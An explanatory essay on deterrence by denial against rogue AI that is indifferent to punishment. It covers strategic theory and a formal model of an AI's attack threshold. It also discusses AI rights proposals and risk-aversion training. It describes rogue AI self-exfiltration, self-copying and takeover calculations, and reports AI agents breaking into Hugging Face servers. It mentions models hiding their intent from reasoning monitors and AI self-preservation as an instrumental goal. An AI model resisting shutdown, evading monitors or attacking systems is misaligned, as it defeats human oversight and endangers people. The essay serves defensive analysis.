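# Deterrence by denial against rogue AI that is indifferent to punishment

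## What is deterrence by denial?

Deterrence by denial means preventing an attack by convincing the would-be attacker that it will probably fail, or will gain too little to be worth the trouble. Its better-known counterpart, deterrence by punishment, prevents an attack by threatening to penalize whoever commits it. A thicker vault door deters bank robbers by denial, and the threat of prison deters them by punishment. Strategists worked out the distinction early in the nuclear age, with governments and armies in mind, and later writers applied it to crime and computer networks.

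In AI safety, the distinction matters for rogue AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its developers and operators did not intend and acts outside their control. Such a system might try to copy itself onto outside servers, steal money, or sabotage the equipment used to shut it down. Threatening to punish it may do little to deter it, since it may have nothing it minds losing. Denial does not depend on the attacker fearing a loss. If the system compares its options before acting and sees that an attack would probably fail, it may leave the target alone, and then nobody has to identify the attacker or decide how to retaliate. Whether real defences would have that effect on a real system is an open question, and the older theory helps mainly by showing what conditions would have to hold.

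### Snyder's distinction

The American political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished denial from punishment in a Princeton research monograph of January 1959. He made the distinction part of a larger theory in *Deterrence and Defense* (Snyder, 1961), which tried to combine the two ideas in its title that writers on strategy had mostly kept apart. In Snyder's theory, a potential aggressor weighs four things: how much he values the objective, how much he expects to lose from the defender's response, how likely he thinks that response is, and how likely he thinks he is to win the objective anyway.

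Punishment deters mainly by increasing the harm an attacker expects to suffer, so even a terrible penalty deters little if the attacker doesn't expect the defender to carry it out. It can also leave the attacker's chance of winning unchanged. A country with nuclear missiles and no army could threaten an invader with ruin and still leave its border undefended. Denial works mainly by reducing the attacker's chance of winning. Troops on the frontier or a lock on the door make the objective harder to get, whatever happens to the attacker afterwards.

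Neither does much to make the attacker want the thing less, although a defender can sometimes reduce what a successful attack would yield. The political scientist Joseph Nye's *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2016/17) gives the example of stockpiling spare generators and transformers. An attacker may still break into the grid's control systems, but the break-in achieves little if power returns quickly.

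The two kinds of deterrence also differ in how likely a response is. Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, compares them using the 1959 monograph. With punishment, the attacker can expect heavy damage if the defender retaliates, but the probability of retaliation is generally low, since a government that retaliates with nuclear weapons invites a nuclear response and may well hesitate. With denial, the damage is lower and easier for the attacker to estimate, and the response is much more likely. An essay in The American Interest on American alliances adds that denial leaves little doubt about what triggers it, because the defences engage when the invader runs into them. The defender does not have to decide at that point whether to retaliate.

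The line between denial and punishment is not perfectly sharp, as Snyder conceded in a passage that Yamashita quotes. Defenders usually hurt attackers in the course of stopping them, and the essay in The American Interest even describes denial as another kind of fear, the fear of losses during the attack itself. If the attacker does not mind being hurt, these losses would deter it only so far as they use up something it needs for its goals, such as money, computing time, or a secret software flaw that becomes useless once the victim notices it.

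Snyder also thought that the two kinds of deterrence could interfere with each other. On Yamashita's account, he argued that a moderate conventional army in Europe made the American nuclear threat more believable, partly because it could stop the Soviet Union from quickly seizing territory and presenting the seizure as an accomplished fact. An army larger than around 40 divisions would have made the threat less believable, because it would have suggested that the Americans wanted to avoid using nuclear weapons at all. Against an attacker that is indifferent to punishment, more denial may be expensive and inconvenient, but it can't undermine the threat of punishment, because that threat already has no effect.

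### Deterrence and defence

Defence means reducing the success or damage of an attack that is made. Yamashita reports that Snyder separated deterrence from defence by saying that deterrence works on the enemy's intentions and defence on the enemy's capability to do harm. If thieves spend a night drilling at a bank vault and go home with nothing, the vault has defended the money but hasn't deterred these thieves. If they instead study the door, price the drills and decide to stay at home, the vault has deterred them, even though nobody has tested its steel.

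If nobody has ever tried to break into a vault, it is harder to tell whether the vault deterred anyone. It may have deterred every thief in the city, or thieves may not have known about it or wanted its contents. Nye raises the same problem about the "cyber-Pearl Harbor" that officials and journalists had been predicting since the 1990s, which had not happened when he wrote. He asks whether deterrence was the reason, and warns that crediting deterrence in a particular case requires carefully reconstructing what would have happened without it.

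Deterrence has failed whenever someone attempts an attack, even if the defences block it. Blocked attempts are much easier to count than attempts nobody made, though, and people often cite them as evidence of deterrence. Nye notes that the Pentagon reported more than 10 million attempted intrusions a day, most of them trivial. Such a count can be evidence that a network's defences are good, but not that they discourage anyone.

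The same hardware often both deters and stops attackers, but it can do one without the other. A convincing dummy camera may deter a burglar, though it would do nothing to stop one. A hidden lock inside a safe may stop a burglar who has already blown the door, but it cannot have deterred him because he did not know it was there. Evidence that a measure stops attacks is therefore not enough to show that it deters them. Hardening is also a fairly safe choice for anyone unsure whether deterrence will work, because a real lock can still stop an attacker who was not deterred.

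### What punishment needs

For a threat of punishment to work, the defender has to detect the attack, attribute it (establish who carried it out), decide to respond, and then retaliate in a way that reaches the attacker and hurts it. The attacker also has to believe all of this before it acts. The essay in The American Interest gives a similar list for states and adds that the threat weakens as the line that triggers retaliation becomes less clear, which rivals have learnt to exploit by advancing in small or ambiguous steps that nobody quite wants to go to war over.

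A defender can be fairly good at every step of retaliation and still pose a rather unconvincing threat, because an attacker's doubts about each step compound. For illustration, if the attacker gives each of the defender's four steps an 80 per cent chance of success and treats them as independent, it should expect retaliation only about 41 per cent of the time.

Attribution is the step that has worried people most in computer networks. Nye contrasts it with the nuclear case, where only nine states have the weapons and investigators know a good deal about the isotopes in each state's material. Almost anyone can write or buy malicious code. Attackers can route their traffic through servers in several countries, work through proxies and plant clues that point to somebody else. An investigator who finds the right machine still has to find the person who gave the order. After thieves took 76 million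 addresses from JPMorgan Chase, many people blamed Russia, but by 2015 the US Justice Department had traced the theft to a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American.

Even when a government knows who attacked it, it may struggle to convince others without revealing its sources. When the US government blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, it did not at first want to disclose how it knew, and many technical experts did not believe it. A leak about American access to North Korean networks reduced the scepticism but exposed a sensitive source of intelligence.

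Nye still sees some role for punishment, because attribution is a matter of degree, governments and private firms have become better at it, and an attacker can never be sure how much the other side has found out. He also mentions a form of punishment that needs no attribution, in which the victim publishes the attacker's code, everyone patches the flaw it relied on, and an expensive weapon becomes worthless. This is arguably as much denial as punishment, since it also makes the next attack harder. The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace* likewise says that better forensics may strengthen punishment over time, while encryption or machine learning may strengthen denial.

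### What denial needs

Deterrence by denial does not require the defender to know who the attacker is. Nye calls it "indifferent to attribution" and describes two ways in which it discourages an attack. Good defences can make the attack look futile. They can also raise what security specialists call the work factor, the time and resources an attacker needs to get in, until these outweigh what the attacker would gain.

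Denial still requires, among other things, that the attacker calculate, meaning that it compares what it expects from attacking with what it expects from holding back. *When Is Deterrence Necessary?* (Schaub, 2009) examines a US military planning document that makes this assumption openly. The document covers only deliberate decisions to act, not automatic responses or accidents. Defences can't deter an attacker that stumbles into a target or attacks out of habit, because it makes no decision for them to influence.

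The attacker must also perceive the defences and believe that they work. If it doesn't notice them, or wrongly thinks it can overcome them, it will overestimate its chance of success. It also needs a better option than attacking. In the planning document that Schaub discusses, the deterrer should not only deny benefits or impose costs but also convince the adversary that restraint will lead to an acceptable outcome. Schaub remarks that the benefits of restraint have not been thought through very well in the literature. This gap matters because even a small chance of success can look attractive to an attacker that expects to lose everything by waiting.

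Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 shows both kinds of failure. One was a failure of perception, as Nye suggests that Japan might have calculated the costs and benefits more accurately if it had better understood how well the United States could recover. He also notes that the American embargo on exports to Japan had led the Japanese to fear strangulation if they did not take a risk. So the attack looked more promising than it was, and the alternative looked very bad. Better harbour defences would have made the attack less promising, but they would not have removed Japan's fear of the embargo.

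Deterrence by denial therefore depends mostly on the attacker's reasoning, information and alternatives, whereas most of the steps in punishment are up to the defender. A government can at least work on its own forensics or resolve. It can also influence some of the conditions for denial, for instance by making its defences visible, but it cannot make an attacker weigh whether an attack is worthwhile if the attacker doesn't already do so.

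### Passive and active denial

Denial can be passive or active. In passive denial, the defender builds obstacles beforehand that work without anyone having to make a decision at the time. In active denial, the defender carries out operations against the attacker's means of attack. Borghard and Lonergan (2021), in *Deterrence by Denial in Cyberspace*, argue that the logic of nuclear punishment fits cyberspace badly and that denial fits it better. They favour active denial, which goes beyond improving defences. Their proposal centres on counter-cyber operations to disrupt the servers, hijacked computers and malicious software that an attacker depends on, so that it cannot mount the attack.

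Interfering with an attacker's equipment may be good policy against foreign intelligence services, but it brings back some of the steps that made punishment difficult. Defenders have to find the equipment, which may sit on machines belonging to innocent third parties, get the authority to interfere with it, and act in time. Against a rogue AI, this might mean searching for copies of the system on rented servers in several countries. Nye mentions a milder form of active defence, in which defenders patrol their own networks. They still have to spot the intruder and react quickly, but they can remove it without identifying it. Passive denial is the basis for hoping that a rogue AI might hold back without anyone having to attribute an attack, decide on a response or retaliate.

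Passive denial needs hardened targets, meaning systems, sites or institutions that somebody has altered in advance so that attacks on them are less likely to succeed. Three examples give an idea of the range:

- An AI company keeps a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) on machines with such a slow outgoing connection that copying them out would take months.
- A bank releases large transfers only after two employees have confirmed them over a separate line, which an intruder in the payment software cannot reach.
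- A water utility fits its dosing pumps with a mechanical limit, so that no command from the control software can raise a chemical to a poisonous level.

Whether a target is hardened always depends on the attacker. The Stuxnet malware destroyed centrifuges in Iran even though they had no connection to the internet. Nye thinks that good defences can eliminate most potential attacks by unsophisticated users, but that at least some operations by a major power's military or intelligence agencies will get through most defences. A bank's two-person rule may stop an ordinary thief but only modestly delay an attacker that can imitate both employees' voices.

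## Would a rogue AI be indifferent to punishment?

Deterrence by denial would matter less if threats of punishment worked on a rogue AI. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory doubt that such threats would work. They argue that deterrence needs an adversary that notices threats, weighs them and changes its behaviour to avoid the penalty, and that a highly capable AI outside human control is unlikely to do this. They think that economic sanctions, legal liability and even military force may no longer deter an AI once it can copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computing power or energy.

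They spend only about a paragraph on this, in a paper on American defence as a whole, and they mix the claim that the AI would not care about punishment with the claim that nobody could inflict it. They describe the AI as self-preserving, so presumably it would care about its own destruction. A dictator in a deep bunker may fear bombs as much as anyone and still ignore a threat to bomb him. If copies keep the AI safe, the threat of shutdown should work better early on. A developer can easily switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but may struggle once the model has spread to rented machines in a dozen countries.

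If a rogue AI did not weigh threats at all, denial would not deter it either. Denial can work where punishment fails only if the AI is good at judging whether an attack would succeed and has little that anyone could take from it afterwards.

### Why punishment might fail

A human offender has one body, whereas an AI system is a set of files that can run on many machines at once. If the police seize one machine, the copies on the others keep running. Salib and Goldstein (2026) suggest in a footnote to their law review article, *AI Rights for Human Safety*, that copies with identical goals that can coordinate are best described as a single decision-maker. For that decision-maker, losing a copy is more like losing equipment than dying. How much the loss matters depends on how many copies it has and how quickly it can replace them. A system with only one stolen copy, running on a rented server,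 loses nearly everything if somebody finds the server.

An AI also has no body to lock up and, under present law, no property to confiscate, because it is itself the property of the company that made it. But a rogue AI would still need resources. If it paid for its servers with stolen money, a bank that froze the account would set back its plans, whether or not the AI felt anything about it. Generous and colleagues claim only that sanctions may stop working after the AI has secured its own computing power or energy, which would be hard to do.

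Many punishments rely on the offender disliking pain, confinement or disgrace. An AI might pursue profits or high test scores without any goal concerning its own welfare. Whether AI systems can suffer is a difficult question, but it matters less here than one might expect. An AI could go to great lengths to avoid a shutdown without feeling anything, and it might give little weight in its decisions to any suffering it did feel. Salib and Goldstein leave mental states out of their analysis because they are interested only in how an AI behaves in pursuit of its goals.

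Finally, there may be nobody identifiable to punish. Generous and colleagues expect AI to make attribution harder by helping people develop weapons that are hard to trace and by producing disinformation about who used them. It is also unclear what counts as the culprit when the attacker is an AI. In July 2026, AI agents broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Lemieux and Abouzeid recount in *Deviant Machines* (2026) that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it, and that OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later. Some of the agents had refused to take part, so retiring an entire model after such an attack would treat the copies that refused the same as those that attacked.

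The law could punish people instead. A project at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law compares AI agents to children, who may act intentionally without being culpable. The project would reserve punishment for humans who fail to build a legal compliance mechanism into their agents or who delegate to them carelessly. This might well make companies more careful, but it would deter a rogue AI only if the AI cared what happened to the company.

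### Three kinds of indifference

Calling a rogue AI indifferent to punishment might mean that it does not mind suffering, that it does not mind losing a copy of itself, or that it does not mind losing future opportunities. A system could easily be indifferent to suffering and to losing a copy, yet still care a great deal about its future opportunities.

Imagine an AI that runs as a thousand copies and is trying to make as much money as possible over the next ten years. A threat to cause it pain has no bearing on that goal. A threat to delete one copy puts only a thousandth of its workforce at risk, and it could probably replace that copy within hours. But if somebody deletes every copy at the end of the first year, the AI loses nine years of earnings. It has a reason to avoid this even if it doesn't fear death or value its own existence.

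The same reasoning applies to most other goals. Salib and Goldstein observe that no system can achieve its goal if someone shuts it down or erases the goal. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate steps, such as staying in operation, are useful for many different final goals.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued that AI need not care about self-preservation, since it has not gone through natural selection. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy (2021) reply in *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* that the arguments on both sides are speculative, so it is safer to assume that a superintelligence would fiercely resist being switched off. LeCun's point is a good reason to doubt that an AI would have a survival instinct, but an AI doesn't need one to see that it can't finish a job after someone has deleted it. Assuming self-preservation may be cautious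 when designing an off-switch, but it is optimistic when the aim is deterrence, because an AI that doesn't care about its future is harder to deter than one that does.

Some AI systems might be indifferent to future opportunities. An agent that cares only about finishing a task by midnight loses nothing if its operator deletes it the next morning. An AI might also expect a successor with the same goals to carry on its work, much as some suicide attackers accept death for a cause that will outlive them. Or it might expect its developer to replace it next month whatever it does.

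These differences affect the attack threshold, which is the lowest chance of success at which the AI would rather attack than refrain. An AI that is indifferent to suffering has one less reason to avoid failure, and one that is indifferent to losing a copy loses little when an attempt fails. If an AI is indifferent to its future opportunities, almost any chance of success can be enough for it to attack. An AI that does care about its future needs better odds, provided that a failed attack would put that future at risk.

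### Making shutdown a credible threat

An AI that cares about its future opportunities is not strictly indifferent to punishment, because it would mind losing all its copies. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy propose to use this by making a superintelligence "mortal". Every device would have features that can eradicate the AI, physically separated from the main processor so that the AI can't tamper with them. AI systems would be identifiable as individuals and accountable for breaking rules. Those that humans allowed to survive a general shutdown could leave backups in a special shelter, so a cooperative system could hope to survive.

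The plan answers the objection that nobody could reach all the copies, but only if it covers nearly every computer in the world. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy say that humans should expect a superintelligence to be inside everything digital, including old thumb drives, and that some devices may need physical destruction. The threat would do much less to deter an AI that expected a few copies to survive on forgotten machines. Like other punishments, it also depends on people detecting the offence and deciding to act. Before the system was complete, a superintelligence might have a reason to attack the people building it.

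### Sanctions as costs

The legal scholars Nerantzi and Sartor (2024) are more hopeful about a kind of punishment. Their paper *'Hard AI Crime'* considers cases where an AI agent intentionally does something that would be a crime if a human did it, but none of the humans involved intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. They don't think it makes sense to blame the agent, but they think the law can deter it if it chooses actions by comparing their expected value and counts sanctions as lowering that value. They call such an agent a *machina economica*, after *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational human of economic theory.

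Their example is a trading agent that can earn 2 units by trading honestly or 10 by manipulating the market. The authorities have a 20 per cent chance of detecting the manipulation, in which case the agent loses 2 units through damage to its reputation. On average, manipulation is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6, so the agent manipulates the market. If the law adds a sanction of 100, the average falls to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (8 − 100) = −10.4, and honest trading becomes the better choice.

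With these numbers, any sanction above 38 would be enough. A sanction of 100 would work as long as the agent put the chance of detection above about 8 per cent. The agent doesn't need a conscience, or even an understanding of what a penalty is. Nerantzi and Sartor argue that the economic theory of crime may fit such machines better than it fits people, because people are often bad at calculating risks and it would be wrong to treat them merely as instruments of deterrence.

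The proposal is weak against rogue AI because it only works if the agent cares about the sanction. Nerantzi and Sartor assume the agent's goals include avoiding financial losses, and in the purely self-interested version they analyse, the interests that count are its user's. A rogue AI may not care whether its user goes bankrupt. The people deploying the agent would have to make it count sanctions as costs, and whatever made the AI go rogue might also have undone that. Nerantzi and Sartor accept some agents may be "non-deterrable", and they leave open whether the people who deploy one should face criminal liability.

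Their approach therefore seems promising for a commercial agent that mostly does what its owner wants but would break the law to make more money. It offers much less against an AI that has abandoned its owner's goals. By contrast, an exchange that cancelled most manipulative orders before they moved the price would reduce the profit of 10 units, which should matter to any agent that wanted the money, whoever the money was for.

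### Giving AI something to lose

Salib and Goldstein agree that threats would fail under present law, but for a different reason. They expect companies to shut down or reprogram even partly misaligned systems, because a replacement whose goals overlap with the owner's by 80 per cent is worth more than one whose goals overlap by 40 per cent. A misaligned AI that understands this expects to lose everything even if it behaves well, so threatening to shut it down for bad behaviour gives it no further reason to behave. Similarly, a legal system that hangs people for robbery cannot deter robbers from murder with a heavier penalty.

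They model the resulting conflict as a game in which humans and AIs each choose whether to attack the other. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000 units of value. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, even though both would have been better off at peace. The exact figures are invented, and the result depends on the assumption that attacking is better than being attacked.

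In the model, promising not to delete AI systems can persuade them to obey humans who exploit their labour, because obedience then brings them 1,500 rather than nothing, while fighting back would bring 1,000. The humans still get 3,500, compared with 3,000 if they leave the AIs alone. But the arrangement is fragile. If a one-sided attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division of it satisfies both sides, because the AIs need at least 1,000 to obey and the humans need at least 3,000 to prefer exploitation. AIs would also have reason to doubt a promise that humans could profit from breaking.

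Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. An AI might supply a cancer drug in exchange for computing time that it could use for its own goals. Both sides would gain from such trades, so both would have more to lose from a war that ended them. The law could also make these rights conditional on AIs not using their wealth to become more dangerous, so that losing them would be a real penalty. The proposal increases the value of refraining, which is what an AI expects to get if it does not attack. This could strengthen deterrence by denial as well as by punishment, since an AI with good prospects has less reason to risk an attack that might fail.

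The most serious objection is that the same rights could help an AI win a war against humans. It could spend its earnings on computing power, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein reply that a war may not be worthwhile even for a side that could win it. If a war destroyed a fifth of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest, each could expect only 40 per cent of the original total, and both would do better to negotiate. They concede that this argument fails for an arbitrarily powerful AI, which could win with trivial losses and would gain little from trading with humans.

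Even in their most favourable model, both sides may still attack if each expects the other to. They would also deny AIs the right to reproduce, because large numbers of coordinated copies could upset the incentives that keep the peace. But denying that right would not stop an AI that has already copied itself onto stolen servers. Their proposal seems better suited to keeping a misaligned AI from going rogue than to restraining one that has already escaped.

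### Punishment that changes the method

The risk of punishment can also change how offenders operate without making them stop. Criminologists call this restrictive deterrence. A drug dealer who is afraid of the police may stop selling on street corners and sell only to customers he knows. The police then see fewer deals and may overestimate how well their patrols have worked.

Lemieux and Abouzeid see an analogy in experiments where penalising an AI model's visible reasoning led it to hide its intent, which made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. The comparison is fairly loose, since a penalty in training alters the model directly, whereas a threat works only if the model takes it into account when deciding what to do. Still, it suggests that punishment might lead a rogue AI that did respond to it to become harder to catch. Denial gives the AI less reason to hide when the obstacle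 doesn't rely on detection. For instance, the mechanical limit on the water utility's dosing pumps works equally well whether or not a command is hidden.

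## When does a low chance of success stop an attack?

Deterrence by denial works by lowering the attacker's chance of success, but even a tiny chance can be worth taking if the attacker loses nothing by trying. Someone who finds a lottery ticket in the street will probably check the numbers, even at odds of millions to one. The same person might refuse to stake a house on a bet with a 90 per cent chance of winning. How far hardening has to lower a rogue AI's chances therefore depends on what the AI stands to gain or lose.

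### The attack threshold

Imagine an AI that has one opportunity to attack and wants to do as well as possible on average. Its decision depends on five quantities:

- p is its chance of success.
- W is the value of success to the AI.
- F is the value of the position in which a failed attempt would leave it.
- R is the value of refraining, including any chance to attack later.
- c is the cost of trying, such as money or computing time that it uses up whether or not it succeeds.

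If the AI attacks, it gets W with probability p and F with probability 1 − p, and it pays c either way. Attacking is the better choice when

pW + (1 − p)F − c > R.

Moving c and F to the other side gives p(W − F) > R + c − F. As long as success is better than failure, dividing by W − F gives the condition

p > (R + c − F) / (W − F).

The right-hand side is the attack threshold. Its numerator is what the AI gives up by trying plus R − F, which is how much worse off the AI would be after failing than if it had never tried. The units are arbitrary, so we can set the value of success at 100.

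| Case | R | F | c | Attack threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good alternative, lost on failure | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Poor alternative, lost on failure | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1% |
| Good alternative, kept after failure | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| The same, but each attempt costs something | 20 | 20 | 2 | 2.5% |

An AI in the first case might have some computing time for its own projects, which it would lose if it attacked and failed. Defences that keep its chance of success below 20 per cent would deter it. In the second case the AI expects little from obedience, so the defences have to keep its chance of success below 1 per cent, which is much harder to engineer.

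In the third case, a defence can deter the AI only by making success impossible, because a failed attempt leaves the AI no worse off than not trying. Lowering its chance of success from 20 per cent to one in a million would matter a great deal to the defender but wouldn't change the AI's decision. Making the alternative more attractive wouldn't help either if the AI could still return to it after failing. With R and F both at 80, the threshold is still zero.

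Denial can deter an attacker only if trying uses up something the attacker values, or if failing leaves it worse off than not attacking. Failure can leave it worse off by damaging it or by ending a good alternative it had. Neither condition requires anyone to punish the AI in the usual sense. If an attempt uses up only 2 units of value, which could simply be server rent, the threshold chance of success rises from zero to 2.5 per cent.

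A misaligned AI may well have a poor alternative to attacking, as Salib and Goldstein argue. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), written for the research organisation Forethought by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and Will MacAskill, gives the example of an AI that wants to make a lot of paperclips and whose only hope is rebellion. For such an AI, R and F would be close to zero, so almost any chance of success would be enough to justify an attack.

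When failure can have more than one outcome, F is the average of their values. Suppose the AI in the first case expected defenders to catch it after half of its failures, and expected to keep its alternative, worth 20, after the other half. F would then be 10 instead of 0, and the threshold would fall from 20 per cent to about 11 per cent.

### What each improvement in security achieves

Most hardening lowers p, and much of it also raises c. Some measures, like the spare transformers in Nye's example, lower W, the value of success. If the spares halved W in the first case, the threshold would rise from 20 to 40 per cent.

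Defence usually improves gradually as an attack's chance of success falls, but a given attacker is deterred only when that chance drops below its threshold. For example, suppose an AI has a 90 per cent chance of success and will attack unless that chance falls below 20 per cent. An upgrade that reduces the chance to 30 per cent stops two-thirds of the attacks that would have succeeded, but the AI still attacks. A second upgrade, to 10 per cent, deters it. A third, to 2 per cent, adds no deterrence because the AI was already deterred.

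The defender does not know the threshold, so the third upgrade may still be a sensible precaution. The number of attempts need not fall in proportion to the chance of success. A security team could spend years lowering that chance and see no fall in attempts, then see them stop after a fairly minor change. If there were many attackers with different thresholds, the decline would be smoother.

### Repeated attempts

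A 1 per cent chance of success per attempt is less reassuring if the AI can keep trying. If a failed attempt leaves the AI no worse off and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. After 300 attempts it is about 95 per cent. Reducing the chance per attempt to 0.01 per cent lowers the chance of a success in 100 attempts to about 1 per cent, but over 10,000 attempts it is again about 63 per cent.

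Repetition does not lower the threshold for each attempt, however. In the last case in the table, where the AI gives up 2 units per attempt and the threshold is 2.5 per cent, an AI with a 1 per cent chance of success would lose on average on every attempt. With a 3 per cent chance, the first attempt is worth making. If nothing has changed after a failure, so is the next, and the AI will go on until it succeeds, which takes about 33 attempts on average. So having to give up a small amount per attempt can make the difference between no attacks and a long series of them.

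The figure of 63 per cent assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently, but some attempts all depend on the same fact. For example, an AI might think there is a 1 per cent chance that the water utility fitted the mechanical limit on its dosing pumps incorrectly. If the limit works, the hundredth dangerous command will fail for the same reason as the first, so repeated attempts leave the AI's overall chance at 1 per cent. Attempts against defences that depend on human attention are closer to independent, since a tired clerk may approve a transfer tomorrow that he refused today.

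Failed attempts can also change the odds of later ones. The defender may find and repair the flaw the AI tried to use, or the AI may learn more from the failure than the defender does. An AI that runs as many copies can partly avoid the effect of repairs by making its attempts simultaneously.

Repeated attempts also carry a risk for the attacker if they can expose it. If the earlier AI with an alternative worth 20 has a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt and is never found, it can keep trying until it succeeds. But if defenders find and remove it after one failure in ten, leaving it with nothing, its chance of ever succeeding is only about 9 per cent. That is below its threshold of 20 per cent, so it does better to refrain. It would also refrain at any detection rate above about 4 per cent of failures.

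Denial therefore depends partly on detection, but not on attribution. Defenders can remove the attacker without identifying it, as with the network patrols that Nye describes.

People disagree about how much defenders would learn from a failed attempt. A LessWrong commenter on *Risk-Averse AIs* argues that people would take an AI's failed takeover much more seriously than evidence of misalignment that an AI gave as part of a deal. A participant in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of the same work expects people to explain the failure away as odd behaviour or one company's isolated mistake, and thinks the news might not even leave the lab. The AI could also design the attempt to look ambiguous if it failed. If the second view is right, an AI may be able to fail several times and lose very little.

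### Attitude to risk

The calculations so far assume that the AI cares only about the average outcome. Many people would prefer a guaranteed $40 to a coin toss for $100, even though the toss is worth $50 on average. An AI that was risk-averse in this way would need better odds before it attacked.

For instance, suppose an AI gets 4 per cent of all resources if it refrains from attacking, all of them if it attacks and succeeds, and none if it attacks and fails. If it values resources in direct proportion to their quantity, it will attack only if its chance of success is above 4 per cent. If it values them by their square root, 4 per cent of resources is worth 20 per cent as much as all of them, because the square root of 0.04 is 0.2. The threshold then rises to 20 per cent, which makes the defender's task much easier.

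Forethought proposes training AI systems to be far more risk-averse than this. The proposal uses constant absolute risk aversion, under which an agent's willingness to take a given gamble does not depend on how rich it already is. In the main example, an AI with wealth of w dollars values it at

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w).

This value never exceeds 1, however large w becomes, and 100 dollars is worth 0.63. A 60 per cent chance of controlling the universe is therefore worth at most 0.6, and an AI would turn it down if it were certain to receive 100 dollars by not attacking and would have nothing after a failed attack.

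The AI might not trust humans to pay. In the essay's example, a risk-averse AI has a 50 per cent chance of taking over and thinks there is only a 51 per cent chance that humans will keep their promise. An offer of about 394 dollars is enough to make it cooperate, or roughly 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future payments at 10 per cent a year. A risk-neutral AI with the same chance of taking over would want more than half the universe, even if it trusted humans completely. An AI whose coefficient of risk aversion was 10,000 times smaller than in the main example would still accept about 3.94 million dollars, or around 1,000 dollars a day.

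The argument depends on the payment. If an AI is equally badly off whether it refrains or fails, and trying has no other downside, any chance of success is enough to justify an attack. This holds however risk-averse the AI is, because it has nothing to lose. The proposal also fails for an AI that is almost certain to win, as Forethought acknowledges, because humans could hardly make payment seem more likely than victory.

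Too much risk aversion creates a different problem. The same essay describes an AI that would choose a 99 per cent chance of stealing 10 dollars over a 51 per cent chance of receiving 394 dollars for cooperating. Hardening only the most valuable targets would do little to stop this AI, because it would prefer small thefts from poorly protected ones.

Current models seem, on the whole, to be moving towards risk neutrality. In its basic test, *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) gave models a choice between a sure payment of 5 to 15 tokens and a coin toss for 20 tokens or nothing. A risk-neutral agent should value the coin toss at about 10 tokens. The researchers estimated that GPT-4.1 valued it at 7.57, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, and they count the last as risk-neutral. But the trend is not inevitable, because across the wider set of tests Claude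 Opus 5 was more risk-averse than the other leading models, and its successor, Opus 5.5, often refused to choose at all.

These results are mildly bad news for denial, since a risk-neutral AI would accept longer odds than a risk-averse one. But every gamble in the study had even odds, so the results don't show how these models would treat the long shots that matter most for deterrence. People often treat very small probabilities differently from even odds, and AI systems might too.

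Developers may be able to change a model's attitude to risk. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote short first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four models to behave as if they always had the description in front of them. They aimed for the curve from Forethought's main example. An agent that follows it values a coin toss for 100 dollars at about 38 dollars, but still prefers a 75 per cent chance of 600 dollars to a certain 5 dollars.

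The training made the models substantially more risk-averse, though unevenly. When the researchers changed the format of the questions, the best versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice in 90 and 95 per cent of cases on average. Models trained directly on the original format did so in only 46 to 57 per cent. With the two Gemma models, direct training worked as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious, turning down gambles it should have accepted.

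All four models also became more likely to prefer immediate rewards. The effect on deterrence is hard to predict. A short-sighted AI may care less about a takeover whose benefits are years away, but it would also care less about the future benefits of staying out of trouble.

The bigger worry is that risk aversion a model learns from small gambles may not survive when the prize is enormous. Dhoot and colleagues cite earlier work by Zhang and colleagues in which risk aversion learned at low stakes partly carried over to astronomically high ones. In a reply to readers of *Risk-Averse AIs*, a co-author was unsure whether anyone could make a superintelligent system reliably risk-averse, and thought the chances somewhat better for less capable systems. Partial success would still help, because the model would attack less often. But it would be unwise to weaken a defence on the assumption that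 the AI is too cautious to attack.

### The closing window

An AI that can attack today may also be able to attack next year, so the value of refraining now includes the value of being able to attack later. Suppose success is worth 100 to the AI, failure is worth nothing, and never attacking is worth 2. The AI has a 5 per cent chance of success now and expects a 15 per cent chance later. Attacking now is worth 5 on average, which is better than never attacking, but the AI waits because attacking later is worth 15.

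Then the defenders announce an upgrade that will reduce a later attack's chance of success to 1 per cent. A later attack would now be worth only 1, less than the 2 that the AI gets by never attacking. Waiting is therefore worth at most 2, while an attack now is still worth 5, so the AI attacks at once. Announcing the upgrade in advance has provoked an attack before the upgrade could deter one.

Preventive war raises the same problem. A state that expects its rival to become stronger may prefer to fight now, even if its chances are mediocre. Some German leaders thought this way in 1914, when they expected Russia to complete a large rearmament programme by about 1917. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon explained this difficulty as a commitment problem. The rising state might like to promise not to exploit its future strength, but it can't bind itself to keep the promise.

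With a rogue AI, the defender is in the position of the rising state. It could hardly promise to leave its systems insecure, and the AI would have little reason to believe such a promise. But if the defender first closes today's best openings, reducing the present chance of a successful attack from 5 per cent to below 2 per cent, it can announce the rest of the programme without giving the AI a reason to attack sooner. It could also install the upgrade before announcing it, but the upgrade would not deter the AI until the AI found out about it.

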